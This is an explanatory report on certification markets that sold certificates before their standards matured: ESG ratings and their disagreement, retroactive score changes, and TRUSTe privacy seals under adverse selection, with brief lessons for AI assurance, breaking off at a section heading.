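# Lessons for AI assurance from certification markets that launched before their standards matured

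## What it means for a certification market to launch before its standards

Assurance is any independent check that gives a third party reasons to trust a claim about a product, a system or an organisation. For example, a factory pays an outside body to certify its quality management, and a cloud provider pays an accountant to examine its security controls. In some assurance markets, certificates were sold for years before anyone had settled what they measured or who would oversee the certifiers. Privacy seals for websites began that way, as did ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Checks on artificial intelligence systems are at a similar stage now, and the older markets are the best available record of what tends to follow.

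### Why buyers want a certificate

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics, traces certification in the United States to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat. In 1894 fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee, and in 1909 John Moody published the first bond ratings. Sellers of wheat, wiring and bonds know more about them than buyers can easily find out.

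Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what happens when nobody closes that gap, taking as his example the used-car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But each owner knows the quality of his own car, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

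At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of cars worth more than 0.75 withdraw, and the average quality falls to 0.375, which a buyer values at about 0.56. At any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, and the missed trades lose an average of half a unit of value per car.

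Economists call the underlying pattern adverse selection. Akerlof took the term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are the ones most likely to claim on it. In a certification market, the least deserving applicants seek a badge most because they gain most from it.

Good sellers have other ways to prove their quality, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences. If proof cost nothing, the best sellers would provide it first, then the next best, until only the worst stayed silent. Dranove and Jin call this "unraveling" and describe the many assumptions it requires, including that buyers correctly interpret a seller's silence. Guarantees also fail where customers cannot judge the work even after paying for it, which is why hospitals rarely offer them. These limits on disclosure and guarantees leave room for an outside inspector.

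Akerlof's model has no inspector, but his numbers can be used to work out the effect of adding one. Suppose a trusted inspector stamps every car of quality above 1 and no others. Stamped cars average 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to buyers. Even the owner of the best car will accept 2, so all the stamped cars sell. Now suppose the inspector is careless and also stamps some of the bad cars, at a rate that buyers know. If a fifth of the bad cars are stamped, a stamped car is worth exactly 2 to a buyer, the least that the owner of the best one will accept. If more than a quarter are stamped, the trade in stamped cars collapses as completely as the trade in unstamped ones. Buyers who do not know the error rate go on paying 2.25, even when the inspector stamps everything and the average car is worth 1.5 to them.

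Imperfect certification can also hurt uncertified sellers. In a theoretical model, Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can leave a market worse off even when it is free, if it is imperfect enough. Certification draws good products out of the uncertified pool, which lowers the average quality of the rest and leads some good producers still in the pool to leave the market.

### From criteria to certificate, and who pays

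Certification begins with criteria, the written requirements against which a certifier, auditor or rater judges. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a standard that sets the pressure a water pipe must withstand and describes how to test it. A scheme combines criteria with rules on who may certify, how, and for how long. Governments, trade associations and some certifiers own schemes. A certifier that owns a scheme both writes the rules and earns the fees.

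The certifier examines applicants by testing, inspection or audit, issues certificates to those that meet the criteria, and may check later whether they still do. The scope of a certificate is what the certifier examined and the questions it asked. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the cord alone would not ensure electrical safety because the heating element could still shock the user.

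An accreditation body checks a certifier's competence and impartiality. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with an international standard written for them and assess one another, with no equivalent body overseeing them. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, now coordinates them and, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has taken over the roles of two earlier bodies. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so the common phrase "ISO certified" loosely refers to a certificate that another body issued against an ISO standard.

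The applicant pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. The criteria are funded partly in other ways, since standards bodies sell copies of their documents and the experts who draft them usually do so on their employers' time. Buyers who rely on the certificate pay for it only through the price of the product and have no say in who does the examining. This lets applicants engage in auditor shopping, which means choosing the certifier or auditor they expect to give the most favourable result.

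Sellers do not always pay the certifier. ESG raters charge the investors who use the ratings, whereas credit raters charge the companies they rate (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022, *Aggregate Confusion*). Under the Orange Book, a computer security scheme, a US government centre did the evaluations itself. Dranove and Jin doubt that removing the seller's fee removes all bias, because an analyst paid by readers still has career interests.

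### Certification, attestation, rating, accreditation

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated criteria. An applicant either gets the certificate or does not.

Attestation is a signed professional opinion, usually an accountant's, on whether an organisation's description of its controls is fair. The best-known example is the SOC 2 report, in which a certified public accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) explains that the company's management writes the description and chooses which services and topics the report covers. A SOC 2 report is therefore not a certificate, though salespeople often treat it as one. A later article in the same magazine, *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, criticises software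 vendors for promising "compliance", a term that SOC 2 examiners never use. ISO defines attestation more broadly, as any statement that something meets its requirements, including a manufacturer's statement about its own goods, and defines certification as attestation by an independent third party.

A rating is a graded score from an outside body, often one the rated party did not request. A company can choose not to apply for a certificate, but it cannot easily stop an agency from rating it on public information.

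An accredited certifier has shown a higher body that it is competent to do the work, but this is at best indirect evidence about any product it has passed.

### The four properties of a mature standard

A mature standard has defined criteria, measurements that different assessors can repeat, evidence that passing predicts good outcomes, and oversight of the certifiers.

Journal of Accountancy's *A New Look at the Attestation Standards* (2001) describes the test American accountants use for defined criteria. The criteria must be objective, measurable, complete and relevant, and the people relying on the report must be able to read them. Criteria from an expert group that took public comment ordinarily pass. If a client's criteria fail, the accountant should decline the job. Few other professions that sell assurance have such a rule, and a firm outside accountancy is free to audit against its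 own checklist.

Measurement is repeatable when two competent assessors who look at the same thing reach the same result. A pressure test on a pipe comes close. Inspection is less repeatable because, as Carnahan and Phelps note, it often depends on professional judgement. Deciding whether a company's oversight of a risk is "adequate" is less repeatable still.

Both properties can be present even when a certificate gives the buyer no useful information, so evidence about outcomes counts separately. Such evidence is available for bond ratings because creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and defaults can be counted. Anyone can compare old ratings with what the borrowers later did. Berg and colleagues contrast this with ESG performance, a concept that rests on diverse and changing values. A rater can hardly show that its scores predict good outcomes until people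 agree on what a good outcome is.

Oversight of certifiers matters because a certifier can profit from being lenient. Dranove and Jin cite American garages that test car exhaust emissions, where a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. They add that this leaves open who certifies the certifier of certifiers.

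### Why sales can start without them

Nothing in the system of accreditation and certification stops a certifier from opening before its standards mature. Accreditation is voluntary in most fields, and ISO advises companies choosing a certifier that a lack of accreditation does not necessarily mean a firm is disreputable. *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), from the accreditors' former association, IAF, is stricter and counts a management system as certified only if the certificate comes from an independent, accredited body. Accreditors have an obvious interest in that view, and they cannot impose it on certifiers who ignore it. An accreditor's own authority need not come from the state. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, lists contracts and market acceptance among its possible sources.

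Buyers do not stop a certification market from launching before its standards either, because someone who cannot tell a safe website from an unsafe one will probably also struggle to tell a strict privacy seal from a lax one. Sellers want something to show now, and the state may too. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

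There is also an innocent reason why a new scheme can seldom have evidence at launch that passing predicts good outcomes. Collecting that evidence requires following a population of certified products for some years. Scheme designers could have finished the criteria and oversight before the first sale, but mostly did not.

### The cases by date

Evaluations under the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, began in 1982, according to Chokhani (1992). *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a memoir by Schafer, who was involved, dates the first draft to 24 May 1982 and the orange-covered version to August 1983. The earliest evaluations must therefore have relied on drafts. A revised version of the criteria became a departmental standard in 1985.

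The starting point for ESG ratings is 1983, when the first agency was founded. TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal, opened in 1997 and at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, regardless of its content. The dates for organic labels, carbon credits and AI assurance are approximate because no single seller opened those markets, and their entries describe the general state of the trade at the time.

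| Case | Sales or evaluations began | Defined criteria | Repeatable measurement | Evidence that passing predicts outcomes | Oversight of certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic food labels (US) | Early 1970s | Each certifier's own | Partial: inspectors could check farm practice | None | None at national level |
| Orange Book | 1982 | In draft | Unproven | None | No separate certifier; a government centre evaluated |
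| ESG ratings | 1983 | Each rater's own | No | None; no agreed outcome | None |
| Carbon credits | Late 1980s | Project by project | No | None | None |
| Web privacy seals | 1997 | Yes, but almost empty | Yes, for the little they covered | None | None |
| SOC 2 reports | 2011 | Yes | Partial: relies on the accountant's judgement | None | Yes: state boards and peer review |
| AI assurance | Late 2010s | Each auditor's own | No | None | None |

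SOC 2 started from the strongest position. The accountants' professional bodies had set its criteria before the first report, and only a licensed accountant could sign. Its weakness was that nobody had shown that companies with clean reports suffer fewer breaches. The privacy seal had criteria too, and any visitor could have confirmed in a minute that a site met them. It is the clearest case of a certificate that was accurate but close to worthless, because a site could meet the requirement with a policy that allowed it to sell its users' data.

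## Why raters disagree: ESG ratings

Several ESG agencies score the same large companies, each by its own method, so researchers can measure how closely the scores agree. Such comparisons are impossible in a market where most products carry only one certificate. ESG ratings are therefore the best-measured case of sellers starting before anyone had defined what they were selling.

### From faith-based investors to financial data companies

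*Aggregate Confusion*, by Berg and colleagues, is the main study of the disagreement and gives a brief history of the trade. Eiris opened in 1983, and Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini, known as KLD, opened in the United States in 1990. Their customers were a small group of specialised investors, including faith-based organisations, who wanted to screen companies on their conduct. As sustainable investing grew, the large suppliers of financial data bought the early raters. Thomson Reuters bought ASSET4, whose scores later carried the names Refinitiv and LSEG, in 2009. MSCI bought KLD in 2010, and Morningstar took a 40% stake in Sustainalytics in 2017. In 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris, formed by a merger of Eiris and another agency, and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM.

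The purchases put well-known financial brands on the ratings but did not produce a common definition of ESG performance. New agencies kept opening, and by 2022 there were more than 140 worldwide, according to *Peer Group Matters* (2026).

### How far apart the ratings are

Berg and colleagues obtained ratings, underlying indicators and documentation from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They chose 2014 as their main year because it had the most companies rated by all six (924). They then rescaled each agency's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1.5 from any agency means 1.5 standard deviations above that agency's average.

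The correlation between two agencies' ESG ratings averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.38 to 0.71 (between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG). At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99, which the researchers calculated from 1998 data by converting letter grades to numbers. Between ESG agencies, the average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. *Unpacking the ESG ratings* (Billio, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) also found the widest spread in governance scores, using a partly different set of raters and 394 companies in the EU and the UK.

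Krippendorff's alpha expresses the agreement of any number of raters as a single figure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for ratings assigned at random. The six ESG agencies scored 0.55, so they disagreed 45% as much as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff preferred values above 0.8 and regarded 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the six ratings together are too inconsistent for an investor to draw even a tentative conclusion about a company's ESG performance. The standard assumes that all the raters are trying to measure the same thing, and defenders of ESG ratings dispute that the agencies are.

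The disagreement is large enough to change which companies an investor would pick as the best. Some companies that Sustainalytics placed in its top tenth, with scores of 1.5, had below-average scores from other agencies. Only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings, though a fifth of the sample is about 184 companies.

Ten years later, raters agreed about as little as before. Kurbus and Rant, in *A legal origins perspective on ESG rating disagreement*, compared the scores that Bloomberg, LSEG, MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics published in April 2024 for 2,392 companies in 53 countries. In the conference version of their paper, the average correlation between pairs of raters is 0.53, and the pairs range from 0.27 to 0.74. The close match with 2014 is partly coincidence, because the set of raters is different and one of them, Sustainalytics, had changed its product. Its scores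 were the closest to the other agencies' in 2014 and the furthest from them in 2024, when they covered only the ESG risks that a company had left unmanaged. The other four raters correlate at 0.62 on average.

Kurbus and Rant also found that raters agreed more on the order of companies from civil-law countries (0.58), which rely more on detailed legislation, than on the order of companies from common-law countries (0.39). But the five scores for a single company were spread more widely in the civil-law group.

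### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences in scope, measurement and weight. Raters differ in scope when, for example, one scores lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when both score labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at the number of labour cases in court. They differ in weight when both give the same scores for lobbying and labour practices but count them differently in the total.

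Separating these sources was laborious because no two agencies break ESG down in the same way. Moody's ESG used 38 indicators and Refinitiv used 282. The researchers listed all 709 indicators from the six agencies and grouped those that described the same attribute into 64 categories. Only ten categories appeared in all six agencies' ratings, including water, energy, product safety and supply chains. Only three agencies covered taxes. Of the 709 indicators, 94 had no counterpart at any other agency, including Refinitiv's measure of growth in net income.

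For each company, the researchers averaged an agency's indicators within each category to get category scores. They then estimated the weights that best turned each agency's category scores into its published ratings. The weighted sums explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other agencies.

With scores and weights in hand, the gap between the ratings that agencies A and B give one company splits exactly into three parts:

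R(A) − R(B) = scope part + measurement part + weight part

- Scope part = C(A only) · w(A only) − C(B only) · w(B only)
- Measurement part = [C(A) − C(B)] · w*
- Weight part = C(A) · [w(A) − w*] − C(B) · [w(B) − w*]

C stands for category scores and w for weights, and the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. "A only" marks categories that only A covers, while C(A) and C(B) without that label refer to categories that both agencies cover. The common weights, w*, are the single set that best fits both agencies' ratings at once.

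Here is an invented company with two invented raters.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Labour practices | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Taxes | 1.0 | 0.2 | Not covered | | |
| Lobbying | Not covered | | −1.0 | 0.2 | |

Rater A's total is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85 and rater B's is −0.15 + 0.25 − 0.2 = −0.10, a gap of 0.95.

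The scope part comes from taxes and lobbying and is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.40. The raters gave the same score for labour practices, so the measurement part comes entirely from water and is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. For the weight part, A's departures from the common weights add 1.0 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to its total. B's departures add −0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the weight part is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The three parts sum to 0.95.

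Suppose the two raters now agree to use the common weights. The gap grows from 0.95 to 1.00, because their different weights had been offsetting a little of the disagreement. If they also agree to drop taxes and lobbying, the gap falls to 0.60. To close it completely, they have to agree on how well the company manages water.

In an early draft, Berg and colleagues examined why Barrick Gold, a mining company, scored 0.52 with Refinitiv and −1.10 with KLD in 2014. Scope accounted for 0.41 of the gap between the agencies' fitted ratings, measurement for 0.77 and weight for 0.42. The agencies' different scores for remuneration alone accounted for about a third of the gap.

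### Why agreeing on weights would not help much

The researchers then calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the gap across all 924 companies. A source that tends to offset the others gets a negative share. Averaged over the fifteen pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. The shares vary a good deal between pairs, as these four show.

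| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all fifteen pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI had the same owner by 2014 and probably drew on similar data, so they measured the categories they shared in similar ways and differed mainly in what they covered. MSCI was also the only agency that explicitly scored how much each issue matters to a particular company.

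Weights explain surprisingly little of the disagreement, given how different the agencies' priorities look. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, and Moody's ESG to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. A likely reason is that a company that scores well with an agency in one category tends to score well in the others, so changing the weights barely moves its total.

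Weights are the easiest thing for agencies to agree on, since they could adopt the same list, and doing so would remove about 6% of the divergence. Removing the 38% that comes from scope would require every agency to drop the subjects that the others do not cover. The other 56% would remain even then, because it comes from agencies giving different answers to the same question about the same company.

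Some of those questions have plain answers. Agencies' scores on whether a company has signed the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business, correlated at 0.92. Their scores on whether one person serves as both chief executive and chair of the board correlated at only 0.59, though that is just as easy to look up. The average correlation for water management was 0.36. On lobbying, companies that Sustainalytics scored higher tended to get lower scores from Moody's ESG. Agencies agree more on the environmental component as a whole than on water or energy alone, probably because some errors cancel out when an agency adds up its categories.

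Weights accounted for little of the divergence in every check the researchers ran, but the exact split between measurement and scope is less certain. Measurement was again the largest source in data for 2017, and its share rose to 60% when the researchers replaced their own categories with 26 broader ones from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board. A different statistical method, however, made scope as important as measurement. The split also depends on how broadly the categories are drawn. If only identical indicators were treated as the same subject, all the divergence would count as scope, because no two agencies use identical indicators. Kurbus and Rant repeated the correlations on 2024 data but not the decomposition, so the figures of 56% for measurement and 38% for scope still rest on data from 2014 and the check on 2017.

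### The rater effect

If measurement errors were random, an agency that was generous to a company on water would be no more likely to be generous to it on labour practices. Berg and colleagues tested this and found that the identity of the company alone explained 22% of the variation in category scores. Allowing each company to be better in some categories than in others raised that to 47%. Also allowing each agency its own general view of each company raised it to 62%. This 15-point increase is the rater effect, also known as the halo effect.

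The researchers did not establish its cause. Agencies may assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so that an analyst's overall impression of a company affects every score. In conversations with S&P Global, the researchers also heard that some agencies do not allow a good score on a question the company has left blank in its questionnaire. A company that skips questions would then lose points across subjects, whatever its conduct. Commercial ties may also play a part. HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* reports research showing that one agency gave higher ratings to companies that shared its owners.

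The explanation about questionnaires fits what Billio and colleagues observed. RobecoSAM, which S&P Global bought, relied only on surveys of companies and gave almost uniform scores across environmental, social and governance performance. At Bloomberg, which used public information and direct contact with companies, social and governance scores had a correlation of just 0.06. Well-run companies may do well at everything, so a high correlation between components does not prove that an agency is wrong, but the two agencies cannot both be right about how closely the components are correlated.

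The rater effect limits how much investors can gain by averaging several agencies' scores. Averaging works best when errors are random, and Berg and colleagues warn that the errors in these scores are not. Adding more indicators from the same agency helps even less if one general impression shapes them all.

Disagreement among raters makes it less clear what a company's managers have an incentive to improve. Billio and colleagues looked at the scores of Bolloré, a French transport group, in 2021. RobecoSAM rated it highly on everything. Refinitiv's scores gave its managers reason to improve governance, Bloomberg's to improve social conduct, and Sustainalytics's to improve both. Managers in that position can choose the cheapest improvement and still point to a rating that rewards it.

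### Scores that changed after the event

A company's ESG rating for a past year can change later, which the comparisons so far do not account for. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) found such changes at Refinitiv by comparing scores for 2011 to 2017 downloaded in September 2018 with scores for the same companies and years downloaded in September 2020. More than 1,500 academic articles had used or mentioned Refinitiv's scores.

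The median overall score was 18% lower in the later version. Environmental scores had fallen by 44%, social by 16% and governance by 7%. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth of the first version were still there in the second, and 59% of all entries had moved to a different tenth. Liang (2021), discussing an earlier draft of the study, noted that 87% of observations had gone down.

Refinitiv had announced a change of method in April 2020 and applied it to past years as well as new ones. It gave issues different weights in different industries. To encourage disclosure, it also gave companies zero instead of half marks when they had not answered a yes-or-no question. Both changes are defensible, but they show how much a score can depend on choices such as how to treat missing answers.

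The announced change does not explain all the differences. When Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared a download from February 2020, two months before the new method, with the one from 2018, only 85 of 29,658 scores were the same. They also found that Refinitiv had altered 86% of the historical scores between downloads on 9 February and 23 March 2021, without announcing it. These later changes were small, and at least 98% of the companies in each top group stayed there. Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of companies, so most of the changes came from how it combined the data. Part of the reason may be that its scores are percentile ranks, so correcting one company's data can shift the ranks of its peers.

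Some of the underlying data also changed. Between November 2019 and February 2021, Refinitiv added, deleted or rewrote 44% of its figures for companies' direct greenhouse gas emissions. The sample's total recorded emissions for 2011 to 2017 rose from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The rewriting matters most for the claim that high scores go with high returns. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not have better stock returns afterwards (coefficient 0.001, t-statistic 0.06). In the rewritten data they did (coefficient 0.031, t-statistic 2.43), and a score one standard deviation higher went with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return a year. Investors could not have earned that extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

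Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive. Investors choose between ESG agencies partly by how well their scores predict returns, so a vendor gains if its past scores turn out to have predicted returns. They show that companies with high returns in a given year tended to have their environmental and social scores for that year revised upwards relative to others. This fits their suspicion but does not establish intent, because successful companies may also answer more questions, in which case the harsher treatment of blanks would have favoured them without anyone planning it.

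Refinitiv told its customers in March 2020 that it would treat scores as final after about three years, then changed this to five years in February 2021. In January 2021 it began selling an additional subscription to its scores as they stood on past dates. To test whether its old ratings predicted anything, users need that record or copies they saved themselves.

### Do the raters simply hold different values?

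Defenders of ESG ratings can answer that disagreement is to be expected. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), written by Jason Jay of MIT and three of the researchers who documented the confusion, argues that how to combine ESG issues into one score is a matter of preference. Some people care most about the climate, others about discrimination or poverty, and no single formula can represent them all. The paper opposes a single official ESG standard for this reason.

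Azarmsa and Shapiro go further in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, arguing that disagreement can be a sign of a healthy market. In their model, two raters assess companies on two subjects. If each rater specialises in one subject, investors get precise information on both, and the ratings disagree as much as possible. If both raters cover both subjects, they duplicate each other's work, agree more and give investors less information. Competition can still push them to cover both. An investor who will buy only when a company looks good on both subjects has little use for a rating that covers one, so each rater broadens its coverage to make its rating useful on its own. Azarmsa and Shapiro conclude that the 38% of divergence due to scope could be beneficial.

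This is a good defence of differences in scope and weight, which together make up 44% of the divergence, but it applies less easily to the rest. Different values cannot explain, for example, why two agencies disagree about whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. Azarmsa and Shapiro acknowledge that raters may also disagree because measurement is noisy. *Do ratings of firms converge?* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2016) tested the defence on six established raters by adjusting for explicit differences in how they define social responsibility, and the disagreement remained.

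The defence also covers some of the 56%, however. Judging labour practices by staff turnover rather than by court cases is partly a decision about what good treatment of workers means, but it falls under measurement in the decomposition. How much of the 56% comes from such choices and how much from plain error is unknown. Investors would need to see the indicators to tell the difference, and a single total score does not show them.

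Berg, Jay and colleagues want companies to disclose standard data, so that rating agencies work from the same facts and differ only in their opinions of them. The evidence so far that more disclosure brings ratings together is discouraging. Kurbus and Rant cite a study by Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, which found that raters' scores spread further apart as companies disclosed more between 2004 and 2016. But those disclosures followed no common standard, so the study does not directly test the proposal.

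### Is there a signal in the noise?

The other defence is that the ratings are noisy but still contain information. Berg, Jay and colleagues treat each rating as a mixture of a company's true ESG performance and noise. This noise makes statistical estimates less precise and also pulls them towards zero. If 60% of the variation in a rating is noise, an ordinary regression of stock returns on that rating will give only 40% of the true effect.

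To correct for noise in the ratings, they predict one agency's rating from the ratings of up to seven others, which keeps the part that agencies have in common and discards the part peculiar to one. They then relate stock returns to the predicted rating. The estimated effect more than doubles and becomes statistically significant, and they put the noise at more than 60% of the score. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a technical paper, reports a median increase by a factor of 2.1, which by the same reasoning would put the noise at roughly half.

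The method depends on the agencies making independent errors. If several of them rely on the same company report, an exaggeration in that report will affect all their ratings and look like signal. Anything else that raises a company's scores across agencies, such as having enough staff to answer every questionnaire, will also look like signal. The ratings therefore share real information, but it isn't necessarily about ESG performance.

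Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries, with ratings from seven agencies, and found very little evidence that ESG ratings were related to returns between 2001 and 2020. The result held for separate rating components, for upgrades and downgrades, and across regions and periods. Noise in their data could hide a modest effect, but even a correction that doubles an estimate close to zero leaves it small. The link with returns that Berg and colleagues report may therefore depend on the agencies, countries and years they studied.

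Even a reliable link between ratings and returns would be weak evidence that the ratings measure conduct. If investors come to prefer highly rated companies, they will bid up those companies' share prices, producing higher returns whether or not the ratings are accurate. A better test would compare the scores agencies originally published with later records of spills, workplace injuries and court judgments.

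## Who seeks the certificate: privacy seals on the web

A privacy seal, unlike an ESG rating, goes only to websites that apply and pay for it, so its value to visitors depends partly on which sites apply. Benjamin Edelman's study of adverse selection is the main evidence on which sites apply, because it compared sites that held a seal with half a million that did not.

### An industry alternative to regulation

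The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an electronic commerce consortium, designed the best-known seal in the 1990s. They called the scheme eTrust and, as American Banker reported, gave it three logos for different levels of privacy. It became a California non-profit under the name TRUSTe on 10 June 1997, according to the FTC's complaint in a later case against it, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015).

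TRUSTe soon replaced the three logos with a single seal. According to *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), a review of such seals by the consultancy Galexia, the logos marked a site's privacy policy as good, OK or bad, and were among several early attempts at higher standards that failed commercially. A site has little reason to pay for a badge that marks its policy as bad.

TRUSTe at first required only that a site have some kind of privacy policy. It later required members to disclose how they used personal information, let people unsubscribe from emails, encrypt credit card numbers and take part in a complaints process called Watchdog. Edelman pointed out that US law already required the unsubscribe function and the card networks already required encryption. A seal cost up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and it concluded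 that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In 1998 the Better Business Bureau, a network of local bodies that handle complaints against businesses, launched a rival seal called BBBOnLine. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices.

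*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) argues that industry set up programmes like these quickly to avoid formal regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress. In 2000, a year after endorsing the seals, the FTC concluded that self-regulation fell well short of the protection consumers wanted. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation had told the FTC that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

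### When a seal should raise trust

Edelman used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal should make a visitor more confident. Let t stand for a trustworthy site, u for an untrustworthy one and s for holding the seal. P(t) is the share of all sites that are trustworthy, P(s|t) is the share of trustworthy sites that hold the seal, and P(t|s) is the share of sealed sites that are trustworthy. Bayes' rule gives

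P(t|s) = P(s|t) · P(t) ÷ [P(s|t) · P(t) + P(s|u) · P(u)]

The seal should raise a visitor's trust if P(t|s) is greater than P(t). Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(t) and multiplying out the fraction gives

P(s|t) > P(s|t) · P(t) + P(s|u) · P(u)

Since P(t) = 1 − P(u), subtracting P(s|t) · P(t) from both sides leaves P(s|t) · P(u) > P(s|u) · P(u), and therefore

P(s|t) > P(s|u)

A seal should raise trust only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do. A certifier could reject half its applicants and still fail this test if enough untrustworthy sites applied.

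Comparing sealed sites with unsealed ones tests the same condition. The overall share of trustworthy sites is a weighted average of the shares in those two groups, so if sealed sites are more trustworthy than average, unsealed sites must be less so. Edelman's January 2006 counts for TRUSTe do not meet the condition.

| | TRUSTe-certified | Not certified | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 | 516,183 |
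| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 | 13,198 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, 874 (0.17%) held the seal, as did 50 (0.38%) of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites. Overall, 2.5% of sites were untrustworthy, but among sites with the seal the share was 5.4%. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

### How Edelman measured trustworthiness

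The classification came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated systems. The systems entered a single-use email address into each form they found and counted the messages that followed. They installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. They also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman took the most visited sites from the records of a large US internet provider that he had agreed not to name. He disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose ratings were an alternative to seals like TRUSTe's.

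SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged sites by different criteria. TRUSTe did not restrict adware, email volume or links to bad sites, so a member could send its users hundreds of messages a week without breaking the rules. Edelman replies that visitors do not study the rules and take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the seal misled people, but his figures do not measure how many members broke TRUSTe's own rules.

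Edelman controlled for a site's traffic, because popular sites might be both safer and more likely to apply, and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, because commercial sites might differ from others. TRUSTe certification was still associated with lower trustworthiness. He also considered that TRUSTe's members might fail more tests simply because they ran complex sites with more to test. Among sites that offered downloads or had email forms, the association was still statistically significant but about half as strong as in the raw comparison, so complexity explains part of the gap.

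BBBOnLine did better. Of its 287 certified sites in the sample, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. At that rate, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of Edelman's regressions. Edelman wrote that the result also held among complex sites, but the coefficient he printed for those sites is negative. The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal had positive value is therefore weak, although one would expect it to do better than TRUSTe because it checked sites more closely. Those checks were slow and caused a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates by the time of the study, and it stopped accepting applications in 2007.

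Edelman's snapshot cannot show whether TRUSTe's result came from adverse selection, with bad sites keener to apply, or from sites behaving worse once they had the seal. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, raised both possibilities and tested the seal again on about 10,000 of the most visited websites, around 4% of which TRUSTe had certified. She found some evidence that certified sites had worse privacy after certification than similar uncertified ones, but the result depended on which measure of privacy she used. Measures of online privacy often conflict, as ESG ratings do.

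### Why a worthless seal can survive

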